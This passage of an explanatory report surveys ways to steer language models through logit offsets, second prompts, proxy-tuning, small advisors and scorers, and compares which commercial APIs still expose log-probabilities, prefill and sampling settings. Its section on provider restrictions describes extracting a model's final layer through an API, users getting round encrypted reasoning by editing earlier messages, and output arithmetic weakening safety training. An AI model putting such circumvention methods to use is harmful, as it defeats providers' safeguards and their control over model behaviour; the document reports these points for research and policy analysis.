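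The loss arises because the formula favours tokens that are unlikely without the passage, and a correct answer the model already knows is likely without it. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 4 with or without the passage, while another name from the passage has a logit of 2.5 with it and −0.5 without it. Ordinary prompting gives the right answer a probability of 82 percent. At α = 1, the other name's logit rises to 5.5 and the right answer's probability drops to 18 percent. Lee and colleagues found such errors. In one example, the passage contained the credit "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice", and the question was who plays Zooey Rice. Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly without the contrast but answered "Zooey Rice" with it.

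Context-aware decoding mixes two effects, because removing the passage also changes the instruction that refers to it. Lee and colleagues separate them by changing one part of the prompt at a time. They use one extra prompt with the opposite instruction (to ignore the passage and use the model's own knowledge) and another with an unrelated passage. They weight the two differences separately, 1.0 for the instruction and 0.5 for the passage.

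| What the extra prompt changes | Contradicting passages (points gained) | Ordinary passages (points gained) |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the passage | 7.8 | −2.1 |
| Substitutes an unrelated passage | 5.8 | −0.3 |
| Reverses the instruction | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| Both substitutions, in separate prompts | 7.2 | 0.8 |

Changing the passage affected the models' predictions about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction. But the instruction mattered mainly where the passage contradicted the model's memory, so amplifying it did little harm elsewhere. The same approach worked on MemoTrap, where subtracting a prompt that asked for a different ending gained 6.0 points, about twice as much as subtracting a prompt without the instruction. The prompt pairs used to build steering vectors follow a similar principle.

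A firmer instruction would be a simpler alternative. Lee and colleagues tested an instruction to follow the passage even if it contradicted the model's knowledge. FaithEval, the second test in the table below, is multiple-choice and uses passages that support a false option.

| Average over six models | NQ-Swap | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction | 56.9 | 63.6 |
| Firm instruction | 60.3 | 64.8 |
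| Standard instruction, with contrast | 64.9 | 70.0 |
| Firm instruction, with contrast | 66.8 | 72.1 |

The contrast added much more than the firmer wording, and the two worked well together. The contrast is also slow, because three runs of the target took 3.1 times as long as one. These tests have short answers, so they don't show whether the method would remain stable over a long text.

Following the passage isn't always desirable either. If a search system retrieves a document containing a false claim, context-aware decoding will make the model more likely to repeat it. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) points out that existing methods of this kind always favour the context over the model's own knowledge, and proposes a more general family of formulas.

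### Scoring words from labelled text

A second prompt strengthens a behaviour that the target already shows to some extent when asked, while a fixed list of tokens doesn't depend on how the target responds to instructions. SWAI, a method by An and colleagues, builds such a list by counting words. In the simplified news articles they used, tokens such as "people", "very" and "because" are typical of elementary English, while "which", "rather" and the ending "-ing" are typical of advanced English.

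To score a token v for a class such as elementary text, SWAI compares its odds in that class with its odds in all the other classes:

s(v) = (log odds in the class − log odds elsewhere) / standard error

The odds are the token's count divided by the count of all other tokens. The standard error is approximately √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the token's counts inside and outside the class. SWAI also adds small constants to the counts to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

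Suppose a token occurs 300 times in 100,000 tokens of elementary text and 200 times in 200,000 tokens of other text. Its odds are three times as high in elementary text, so the difference in log odds is 1.1. Dividing this by the standard error of 0.09 gives a score of about 12. If the token occurred only three times in the elementary text and twice in the other text, the odds ratio would be the same, but the standard error would be 0.91 and the score only 1.2. Dividing by the standard error keeps chance occurrences of rare words from dominating the list.

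At each step, the program takes the target's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. This multiplies their odds against the other candidates by about 4.5. As in contrastive decoding, the restriction to likely tokens protects fluency. It also makes the choice of which tokens get the bonus depend on the context, even though each token's score is fixed.

An and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite news articles at three reading levels and short requests at three levels of politeness. GPT-4o judged the level of each result.

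| Method | Reading level (percent correct) | Perplexity | Politeness (percent correct) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1 | 12.0 | 56.7 | 18.6 |
| *DExperts* | 35.1 | 13.1 | 68.8 | 15.6 |
| SWAI | 84.5 | 8.9 | 77.2 | 25.9 |

The large advantage on reading level is measured against a weak prompting baseline. An and colleagues prompted the pretrained version of Llama, which has no instruction tuning. Such a model continues text and often does not follow a request to paraphrase an article at an elementary level. Its score of 37.1 percent is close to the 33 percent expected from guessing, and a chat model would probably do much better with the same prompt.

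The *DExperts* result is also hard to interpret. Its other reported scores include an average precision of exactly one third and no agreement beyond chance. This pattern arises when either the requested level or the judged level is the same for every text, so the result is weak evidence of how well *DExperts* controls three levels. On politeness, SWAI's lead was smaller and its text had higher perplexity. On toxicity, the two methods scored almost the same, with 78.3 percent for SWAI and 76.9 percent for *DExperts*.

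There is better evidence that the word scores themselves matter. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among tokens, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points. Using the scores for advanced text to steer towards elementary text reduced accuracy from 91.7 to 9.5 percent. Three human annotators recognised the intended level in 78 percent of elementary texts, 63 percent of intermediate ones and 73 percent of advanced ones, although the percentages imply only 17 texts per level.

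The strength needs tuning, because an offset of 1.5 did better than 1.0, which gave 64.7 percent, and better than offsets of 2.0 or more. The main scores also measure style and perplexity rather than whether the text is correct, which is a limitation. One elementary sample about the Amazon includes the phrase "rainforest does not exist only in Africa".

### Learning the list from rewards

Counting words works for style, where labelled examples show which words to favour. For goals such as correct or shorter answers, Cohen and colleagues learn the offsets from the target model's own answers. These offsets form a logit bias, a single vector δ with one number for each token, which the program adds to the logits at every step.

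The ideal offset for a token, the logarithm of its soft value V(v), normally changes with the prefix. One vector is enough if

log V(v) = δ(v) + c

after every prefix, where c may depend on the prefix but not on the token. The softmax ignores c, so the requirement is that the correction favours the same tokens over the others, by the same amounts, wherever they might appear. This is plausible for a token that ends the answer once the work is complete, but not for the digits of a calculation.

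To estimate δ, the program generates many answers with the unmodified target, scores them and picks random positions in each. For each token it computes

V̂(v) = (1/M) Σ exp(r/β) / p₀(v | prefix)

where M is the number of sampled positions, r is the reward, and β is the penalty for moving away from the original model. The sum includes only the positions where the target chose v. Dividing by the token's probability compensates for the fact that likely tokens turn up more often.

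For accuracy, Cohen and colleagues choose the reward so that exp(r/β) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a token has a probability of 0.2 at every position, it will appear at about 200 of 1,000 sampled positions. If 120 of those answers are right, the estimate is 120 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.6, which is the share of right answers after that token. Another token with a probability of 0.01 appears ten times, in three right answers, so its estimate is 3 × 100 / 1,000 = 0.3. The first token's offset should then be higher by log(0.6 / 0.3), or about 0.7. But one more right answer would raise the second estimate to 0.4, so the offsets of rare tokens are unreliable. To reduce this problem, Cohen and colleagues add a constant to every estimate before taking the logarithm, which moves poorly measured offsets towards a common value.

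The estimator needs only the target's answers and the probabilities of the tokens in them. If an interface accepts a logit bias, the provider can apply the finished vector throughout the answer, so the user doesn't have to send a request for each token.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement in average reward:

improvement ≥ (σ²/R)(1 − exp(−R/β)) − Rε√(T/8)

Here σ² is the average variance of the reward among the original model's answers to the same prompt, R is the range of the reward, and T is the length of the answer in tokens. The error ε is the greatest distance between the ideal offsets and the fixed vector after any prefix. The first term is a guaranteed gain from ideal offsets, which is larger when the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on the same prompt. The second term is the penalty for using one vector everywhere, which grows with the length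 of the answer.

When answers are scored as right or wrong, R is 1 and σ² is at most 0.25. For 1,024-token answers, the second term is 11.3ε, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if ε is below about 0.022. A fixed vector will rarely be that close to the offsets, which often differ by whole units. The bound therefore helps explain when the method should work, but it offers little assurance for long answers.

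In practice the gains were small. With the logit bias, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved from 30.3 to 33.1 percent on MATH and by less on GSM8K. On graduate-level science questions (GPQA), it rose from 22.2 to 28.9 percent, while LoRA fine-tuning by reinforcement learning reached 31.1 percent. The bias therefore achieved 75 percent of the gain from fine-tuning, but the test had only 45 questions. The original model answered 10 correctly, the model with the bias 13, and the fine-tuned model 14.

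Some of the improvement likely comes from keeping the model on task and ending the answer properly, which a better prompt might also achieve. On MATH, the vector most strongly promoted the end-of-text marker and the word "Problem", which the program treated as a signal to stop. It suppressed words such as "Question", "Examples" and "Lesson", which often begin a new exercise or a digression. The original model's scores were also low for an instruction-tuned model. It solved 33.9 percent of GSM8K, while its pretrained version solved 55.3 percent with worked examples in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*.

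Cohen and colleagues also trained vectors to shorten answers without reducing accuracy. Fine-tuning had the same aim.

| Average tokens per answer on MATH | Original | Logit bias | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 316 | 299 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 941 | 864 | 466 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,018 | 1,018 | 276 |

For Llama, the fixed vector achieved about a sixth of the reduction from fine-tuning, and for Qwen it had almost no effect. The Llama vector raised "Use" and a single line break, and lowered "Using" and a double line break, which tend to start longer explanations. It also suppressed "Check", whether the check was useful or redundant, so strengthening the vector to shorten answers eventually reduced accuracy.

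### What each offset can express

The main difference between these methods is how far the offset can respond to the text so far.

| Source of the offset | Changes with context? | What determines its direction | Models run for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned logit bias | No | A reward | Target |
| Word scores (SWAI) | Only in which tokens are candidates | Labelled text | Target |
| Weaker model | Yes | What the target does better than the weak model | Target and weak model |
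| Second prompt | Yes | An instruction, persona or document | Target, two or three times |
| Tuned pair | Yes | Training data | Target and two small models |

A fixed vector can make a model use simpler words or finish sooner, because the same tokens serve those goals in most contexts. It can't make the model follow the document about the World Cup. Adding 1 to the logit of "Three" would correct that answer, but it would also make "Three" more likely when the question is how many sides a square has. SWAI has the same limitation, since it would favour "Three" wherever that token was a likely candidate.

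A weaker model or a second prompt gives "Three" a higher score only where the context supports it. The second prompt comes closest to proxy-tuning because it lets the user choose the goal, but it works only if it changes the target's next-token probabilities. Otherwise the difference is zero, and increasing the strength has no effect. Tuning a small model can create preferences that no prompt would bring out, but those preferences must also suit the target.

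## What do commercial interfaces still allow?

Nearly every result so far comes from open-weight models, whose full logits researchers can read. Liu and colleagues also tried proxy-tuning on a closed chat model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each step. It also couldn't continue a partial answer, because every response began a new turn, so the researchers could steer only the first token. They therefore used multiple-choice questions, where one token is a complete answer, and reweighted the probabilities of the letters A to D.

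Liu and colleagues wanted to bring GPT-3.5 up to date. Its training data reportedly ended in September 2021, and the 3,531 test questions came from news sites between June 2022 and December 2023. To make the expert, they trained Llama 2 7B on ten articles they had retrieved for each test question. They left out the 1.8 percent of questions for which none of the four letters appeared among the five tokens.

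Proxy-tuning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2 to 56.5 percent, or about 80 more correct answers. This statistically significant gain came from steering GPT-3.5 with two much weaker models, an expert that scored 37.2 percent on its own and an anti-expert that scored 28.4 percent.

This shows that a pair of small models can pass some new knowledge to a stronger closed model through a narrow interface. But the expert was trained on articles chosen for these questions, and a user who doesn't know the questions in advance couldn't do that. Even so, GPT-3.5 gained only 2.3 points, while the expert gained 8.8 from its training. There was no directly tuned GPT-3.5 to compare with, so we don't know how much of the gain from direct tuning this method achieved. The researchers also didn't try putting the articles in the prompt, which is simpler and might have worked better. The test was multiple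 choice with four options, so it doesn't show whether a correction stays useful over a long answer.

### What an interface has to provide

To steer a whole answer, a user first needs probabilities for enough tokens. The user can compute an offset for every token but has the target's scores only for the listed ones. An unlisted token can't be more likely than the last token on the list, and this limit is often enough to determine which token scores highest after the offsets are added. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 60 percent and the twentieth, the last on the list, has 0.1 percent. An unlisted token can overtake the first only if its offset is higher by more than log(600), or about 6.4. If no unlisted token's offset is that much higher, a program that always picks the top-scoring token makes the same choice as it would with full logits.

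Shorter lists give less protection. If the list stops at the fifth token, with a probability of 2 percent, the threshold falls to 3.4. Random sampling is harder to reproduce with any short list, because the user doesn't know how the remaining probability is divided among the unlisted tokens. Some corrections also depend on very unlikely tokens, such as the four hash signs that marked the final answer in Liu and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

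For proxy-tuning, the interface must also let the correction change with each new token. It can either accept a new logit bias at every step of a single request, or let the user prefill the answer so far and request one token at a time. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's APIs, describes a more limited interface, in which each request can include only one set of logit biases, with values between −100 and 100. This works for the fixed vector that Cohen and colleagues learned from rewards, but not for proxy-tuning.

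Prefill and a logit bias would be enough for proxy-tuning, even if the interface returned no probabilities. The offset comes entirely from the small models, so a program could send it as the bias, ask for one token, and repeat. Amplifying the effect of a second prompt wouldn't work this way, because computing that offset requires the target's own scores.

Control over sampling matters less. If the user's program picks each token from the returned scores, the provider's sampling settings have no effect. If the provider picks the token after adding a bias, the user needs control of the temperature, for example to set it to zero so that the highest-scoring token is always chosen.

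### Reasoning that the user cannot see

Many commercial models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the provider hides it. Hiding the reasoning makes logit arithmetic much weaker, even when the interface returns every probability for the visible answer.

Suppose a model must answer A or B. Without reasoning, it gives A a probability of 60 percent and B 40 percent, and an offset of 1 for B raises B to 64 percent. Now suppose the model first reasons its way to A. When it then writes the answer, A might have a probability of 99.9 percent, and the same offset would raise B only from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. An offset above 6.9 would make B the more likely answer, but it would overrule the model's reasoning. The user would have to steer the hidden tokens to influence the decision while the model is making it. Zhang and colleagues did this with open-weight reasoning models, correcting the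 solution from its first token.

Hidden reasoning also breaks proxy-tuning's assumption that all three models have the same prefix. The target would have thousands of tokens of its own reasoning in context, while the expert and anti-expert would have only the question and the visible part of the answer. Their offset might then correct a mistake that the target had already identified in its reasoning, or favour a method that it had already ruled out. Building an answer one token per request adds another problem, since the target might reason afresh each time and switch to a different answer halfway through a sentence.

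Anthropic doesn't return the raw reasoning of its newer models. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June with its reasoning text omitted by default, though developers can request a summary. Since 27 May, the API has reported how many of the billed tokens were reasoning.

A logit bias could influence hidden reasoning if the provider applied it to the reasoning tokens too. OpenAI says the bias changes which tokens appear in the "completion" but doesn't specify whether that includes the reasoning. Users couldn't check the effect directly.

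### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI's current rules depend on whether the model reasons. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, tells them to remove requests for log-probabilities, along with the temperature setting, unless they have turned reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow this. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two models that the guide recommends for the hardest work, don't. (The guide also advertises "mid-turn steering", but this means sending the model new written instructions while it works.)

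OpenAI's API reference says users can request log-probabilities, where available, for up to 20 tokens per position. Liu and colleagues received only five, while GPT-3 Ada returned 100 in the *DExperts* experiments. The API has not always returned what the documentation allows. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer tested four models with a range of settings. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per position, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4 returned server errors for requests of two or more. All four still returned the log-probability of the chosen token. Another developer later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for 20 alternatives, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

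These tests conflict with a claim in *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta researchers of how far findings about open models apply to closed ones. The study left out the GPT-5 family on the grounds that the family exposes no log-probabilities. The forum thread suggests an explanation. The original GPT-5 models rejected requests for log-probabilities, saying that reasoning models don't support them, while GPT-5.1 and several later models accepted the requests with reasoning turned off. The claim is therefore right about the original GPT-5 models but too broad for the whole family.

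OpenAI's API accepts the model's earlier replies as part of a conversation, but its reference page lists no setting for continuing an unfinished one. A feature called Predicted Outputs lets the developer supply text that the answer will probably contain, but it uses that text only to speed up generation where the model's own tokens match it. A user can also paste the partial answer into a new question and ask the model to carry on, but the model then scores tokens for the start of a new reply, which may open with a remark or repeat what came before.

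Anthropic has tightened its rules during 2026. According to its release notes, Claude Opus 4.7, launched in April, and Claude Opus 4.8, launched in May, return an error if a developer changes the temperature or similar settings from their defaults. Claude Fable 5 rejected prefill in June. By October the restrictions had reached the cheaper models, so code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5 if it uses prefill or sampling settings.

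Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* keeps all these limits for the models the company released on 9 November. Reasoning is always on, and prefill returns an error. The guide advises developers to leave out the sampling settings and to replace prefill with instructions in the system prompt. Claude models also expose no log-probabilities, according to Chlenski and colleagues. Without scores, bias or prefill, an outsider has nothing to apply an offset to. Claude Opus 5 lets developers turn reasoning off at some settings, but that wouldn't help.

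Google moved in the other direction for a while. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers. The feature showed the probabilities of the chosen token and its leading alternatives.

Users report that logprobs support has since disappeared from newer Gemini models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's forum, a developer had been using the feature with previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until the API began to return the error "Logprobs is not supported for this model". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another user, J_Kvt, got no logprobs from either model on Vertex AI or Google AI Studio, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. According to a third thread, *Missing logprobs support in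 Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a newer Google API has no fields for requesting them.

The wording of the error suggests a deliberate restriction more than a fault, but the sudden change could also have been a configuration mistake by Google. Gemini 4's status is uncertain because neither Google's announcement nor these threads cover it. The table below combines the companies' documentation with these reports, and a dash marks points that the Google sources don't settle.

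| Models | Log-probabilities | Continuing a partial answer | Sampling settings | Reasoning | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Up to 20 tokens | No documented way | Yes | None | Late 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Up to 20 tokens, with reasoning off | No documented way | With reasoning off | Optional | Late 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No documented way | No | Always on | Late 2026 |
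| Claude Opus 5 | No | Rejected | Defaults only | Optional at some settings | November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | Rejected | Defaults only | Always on | 9 November 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | – | – | – | July 2025; user reports since |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash | No, according to users | – | – | – | Undated user reports |

These rules rule out most of the methods described so far. Proxy-tuning a whole answer isn't possible on any of the OpenAI or Anthropic models in the table. Steering a one-token answer is still possible on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the OpenAI models that return log-probabilities. On these models, a user could repeat the GPT-3.5 experiment, or ask a multiple-choice question with and without a document and amplify the difference. Short lists work well for classification because, as Chlenski and colleagues point out, the likely tokens are usually a small, predictable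 set of labels. They expect many more missing values in open-ended tasks.

A fixed logit bias is the main exception, since it doesn't require continuing a partial answer. Even the models that failed to list alternatives returned the token probabilities needed to estimate one. But OpenAI warns that support for each setting varies by model, especially among newer reasoning models, so a user would have to check that a particular model accepts a bias. The gains Cohen and colleagues found were also small.

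Open-weight models avoid most of these limits, even for people who don't own the hardware. Chlenski and colleagues obtained log-probabilities from 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama hosted by another company. Hosting companies choose what to return, but their customers can instead rent a server, load the same weights and read every logit, which customers of a closed model can't do. Someone who needs proxy-tuning for long answers therefore has good reason to start from an open model, even if a closed one is more capable.

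### Why providers restrict these outputs

Token probabilities reveal more about a model than its text does. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used ordinary API access to recover the entire final layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. The recovery was up to symmetries, meaning changes that do not affect the model's output. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5's activations, which OpenAI had not published, and estimated that recovering that model's final layer would cost less than $2,000.

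One layer is a small part of a model and isn't enough to run a copy. But the result showed that outsiders could read trained weights through an interface meant only for text and a few numbers. Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The paper's proposed defences include adding noise to the returned values and refusing requests that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities.

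A second concern is distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the company encrypts its models' reasoning to prevent this, but some users got round the encryption by editing earlier messages in a conversation. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the API now returns an error if a user edits earlier messages and then sends the old reasoning back. Developers can choose to have the reasoning removed instead. On four other recent models, the rule applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

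Anthropic says it protects its models' reasoning because a copied model can inherit abilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development, and because organised campaigns use thousands of fake accounts. This doesn't directly explain why it withholds log-probabilities for the visible answer. Those would also help a copier, since each step would supply scores for many tokens instead of a single choice. How much they would help depends on how many tokens the provider returns scores for at each step and how many requests it allows.

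Watermarking, which lets a detector identify text as machine-written, may be another reason to control sampling. Anthropic announced on 3 November that three of its models now watermark their text on some platforms. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may omit the watermark if the developer has changed the temperature or similar settings. Anthropic began preventing developers from changing those settings on newer models months before the announcement, and it doesn't give watermarking as the reason.

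Output arithmetic can also weaken a model's safety training. A provider that returns enough scores for users to steer every token therefore has less control over how its model behaves.

Researchers who want access to output probabilities argue that withholding them also has drawbacks. Liu and colleagues urge companies to share them "at a minimum", so that customers can adapt a model to their needs while its weights stay private. Chlenski and colleagues see the main benefit as outside scrutiny. The difference between two answers' log-probabilities measures how strongly a closed model favours one over the other, and outsiders can remove a sentence from the prompt to see how far that preference moves. They can then compare the results with the same measurements on an open model to see whether it is a reliable stand-in for the closed one. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave the Claude models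 out of their study because probabilities were not available, although they think the most widely used closed models most need this scrutiny. Dong, writing for Google, also recommended log-probabilities to developers as a way to see why a model chose one word over another.

The extraction finding is a weak argument against sharing short lists of log-probabilities. OpenAI changed its API in response, but years later it still documents 20 log-probabilities per position for some models, so it evidently considers the remaining risk acceptable there. The case for hiding reasoning is stronger, because people who copy models want the reasoning most. But a provider could hide the reasoning and still return a few scores for the visible answer. That would support much of the research that Chlenski and colleagues describe, though it would do little for steering, which also needs prefill and some influence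 over the reasoning. On the most restricted models, users can change an answer only by working with its text or by using controls that the provider runs on its own servers.

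## What can a small model do when only text comes back?

When an interface returns no scores and accepts neither a logit bias nor a prefill, a small model can still write text for the target to read before answering, or choose among the target's answers. Both approaches exchange only text, so the two models don't need to share a vocabulary.

### Advice before the answer

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, train a small open-weight model, the advisor, to write guidance for each query. The closed target reads the query and the guidance, then answers. Training changes only the advisor's weights:

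1. The advisor reads a task and writes several different pieces of advice, for example eight.
2. The target attempts the task once with each piece.
3. A program scores the results.
4. Training makes the advisor more likely to write advice that scored above the group's average, and less likely to write advice that scored below it.

The advisor learns nothing from a task if all eight attempts earn the same score, so the researchers removed software problems that the target had failed in all five trial attempts.

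One task is to write reviews for named users, whose preferred lengths don't appear in the prompt. For a user called Matei, who wants ten words, the advisor made up a preference for 500 to 600 words before training and advised eight to ten afterwards. For harder tasks, the target makes a first attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the target revises. In long software tasks, the advisor comments after every five actions.

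The table compares trained advisors with GEPA, a program that searches for one good prompt to use on every query. Most advisors started from Qwen2.5 7B or similar small models. The translation task is from Kalamang, a language with very little written text, and is scored by similarity to a reference translation. A human expert scored 51.6.

| Task | Target | Alone | GEPA prompt | Untrained advisor | Trained advisor |
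|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations (percent correct) | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 | 58.4 | 52.0 | 76.8 |
| Kalamang to English (score) | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Software fixes (steps, fewer is better) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | – | 13.7 | 14.4 |

On the software tasks, the untrained advisor reduced the number of steps the most, but the target model then fixed only 52.6 percent of the problems instead of 61.2 percent. Training the advisor restored the original rate and kept most of the reduction in steps. On the tax tasks, GEPA's prompt did worse than no optimisation, so this comparison may understate what a good fixed prompt can do.

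The trained advisor's advantage over fixed prompts was largest for hidden preferences. With five users, it scored 0.94 out of 1 for review length, while GEPA barely improved on the unadvised model. The advisor also beat a prompt that listed every user's preference. But GPT-4o mini had to find the relevant line in that prompt, and a program that inserted only the current user's line might have done as well. The more important result is that the advisor learned the preferences from scores alone.

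### Training with a cheap target

Training an advisor on 200 examples for 20 rounds, with eight pieces of advice per example in each round, takes 32,000 calls to the target model. Asawa and colleagues estimate that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, so they trained the advisors with cheaper models and then used the same advisors with stronger ones.

| Task | Trained with | New target | Alone | With advice |
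|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Kalamang to English | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Kalamang to English | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Software fixes (steps) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| Software fixes (steps) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Review length (reward) | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.84 |

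The advice helped in every case, even across companies. But the tax test had only 25 examples, so GPT-5.2's gain amounts to between four and five more correct answers on average. The software problems also all came from one Python library. The advice cut Gemini 3 Pro's steps by 17 percent. The paper's abstract gives 24.6 percent, but that figure fits Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 gained little on Kalamang because it already translated better without advice than GPT-4o mini did with it.

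Asawa and colleagues also compared advice with direct tuning, which few text-only experiments do. Direct reinforcement learning raised the Kalamang score of the open model Qwen2.5 7B from 31.2 to 42.4. Advice from a 3B model raised it to 39.0, 70 percent of the gain from direct tuning. Both scores were still rising when training stopped. On the MATH-500 competition problems, a trained advisor gave GPT-4o mini no significant improvement. Advice seems to work when it supplies a fact, a procedure or a preference that the target lacks, and a 7B advisor can supply little of that in mathematics.

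Training on a score for a whole task doesn't show which piece of advice was at fault. The later *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having another model review failed tasks and propose corrections to particular pieces of advice. Some corrections are useless because the target would have acted the same way without them. To filter these out, the advisor computes the probability of the target's recorded response with and without the original advice. It learns mainly from corrections at points where the two probabilities differ substantially. This resembles the contrast between two prompts, but the small model computes all the probabilities, so the target only needs to return text.

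The main test, BFCL-v3, requires a model to use software tools over several turns. The small advisors are versions of Qwen3-8B.

| BFCL-v3 (percent correct) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 57.8 | 54.9 |
| Fixed prompt from GEPA | 59.4 | 58.0 |
| Untrained small advisor | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| Target's own model as advisor | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Small advisor trained on scores alone | 61.4 | 58.9 |
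| Small advisor trained with *AdviSD* | 67.8 | 63.1 |

An advisor trained on scores alone beat the fixed prompt by one or two points, a much smaller lead than in the earlier experiments. The filter accounts for much of the remaining gain, since training on the same number of randomly chosen corrections gave 62.9 and 60.6 percent. Without retraining, the advisors also raised scores on four other sets of tests by an average of 2.7 points for Gemini and 3.6 for Claude, while the GEPA prompts lowered every score on those tests. Advisors trained for Gemini also worked with Claude, and vice versa, but not as well as advisors trained for the model they were used with.

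A small model can also write a fixed prompt, after which the advisor is no longer needed in everyday use. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a 9B model to read ten of a target model's graded attempts and write one prompt for the whole task. On a set of puzzles, its prompts raised the open model gpt-oss-20b's score by 16.8 points to 51.6 percent, compared with 44.8 percent for prompts by the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol. The skill transferred to gpt-oss-120b, which gained 12.3 points, but hardly to closed models, where the average change was +1.2 points for GPT-5 nano, −2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano and −1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

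### Choosing among drafts

*BBox-Adapter* trains a small model, with 0.1 or 0.3 billion parameters, to score the target's output, without changing the prompt. The target proposes several versions of the next sentence, the scorer rates each partial answer, and the program keeps the best three and asks the target to continue them. It finally returns the highest-scoring answer. A cheaper version asks for several complete answers and picks one.

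The method aims to sample from

p(y) ∝ p_target(y) × exp(g(y))

where g(y) is the score. This is the formula for the optimum in reinforcement learning, with g in place of r/β. To train the scorer, the program shows it one good answer among several of the system's own and raises the good answer's share of exp(g). With perfect training, g would equal the log ratio between the probability of an answer in the desired data and its probability under the target, up to a constant. A logit offset estimates the same kind of ratio for each token. The scorer can only apply it to text that the target has already produced.

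The results are from 2024 and use GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they include a comparison with direct tuning through Microsoft's Azure service. The good answers used in training came from the datasets and from drafts that GPT-4 selected.

| Test (percent correct) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | With scorer | Directly tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 66.6 | 72.3 | 76.9 | 55 |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 74.3 | 69.9 | 279 |
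| TruthfulQA | 77.0 | 83.6 | 95.0 | 37 |
| ScienceQA | 72.9 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 107 |

The 279 percent on GSM8K is so high because fine-tuning barely improved accuracy there. A better comparison is the open model Mixtral on StrategyQA. The scorer raised accuracy from 59.9 to 66.1 percent, while LoRA tuning with a similar number of parameters raised it to 73.8, so the scorer closed 44 percent of the gap.

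The scorers trained on GPT-3.5's answers transferred unevenly to other models. On StrategyQA they improved Mixtral by 4 points and the older davinci-002 by 15, but on GSM8K neither model gained more than 0.2 points. Mixtral solved 47 percent of the GSM8K problems without a scorer, so right answers can't have been rare among its drafts, and the scorer probably failed to separate them from wrong ones.

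Zhou and colleagues' search over stretches of text needs no specially trained scorer, because it rates them with an existing pair of small models, one tuned and one untuned. With a 7B pair, it raised the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 16.0 to 20.1 percent, although the small tuned model's own win rate was only about 10 percent. A successor, *W2S-AlignTree* (2025), explores a larger tree of continuations, but it can't run on text alone because it uses the target's token probabilities to choose branches.

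Selecting text one segment at a time also requires the target model to continue a partial answer. If an interface rejects prefill, the user can reliably choose only among complete drafts.

### What selection cannot reach

Suppose that the target gives the wanted answer with a probability of 0.01 and that the scorer is perfect. The chance that at least one of eight independent drafts contains this answer is

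1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077

so 92.3 percent of the time there is nothing good to select. An even chance takes 69 drafts. If the answer's probability is 0.0001, an even chance takes about 6,900.

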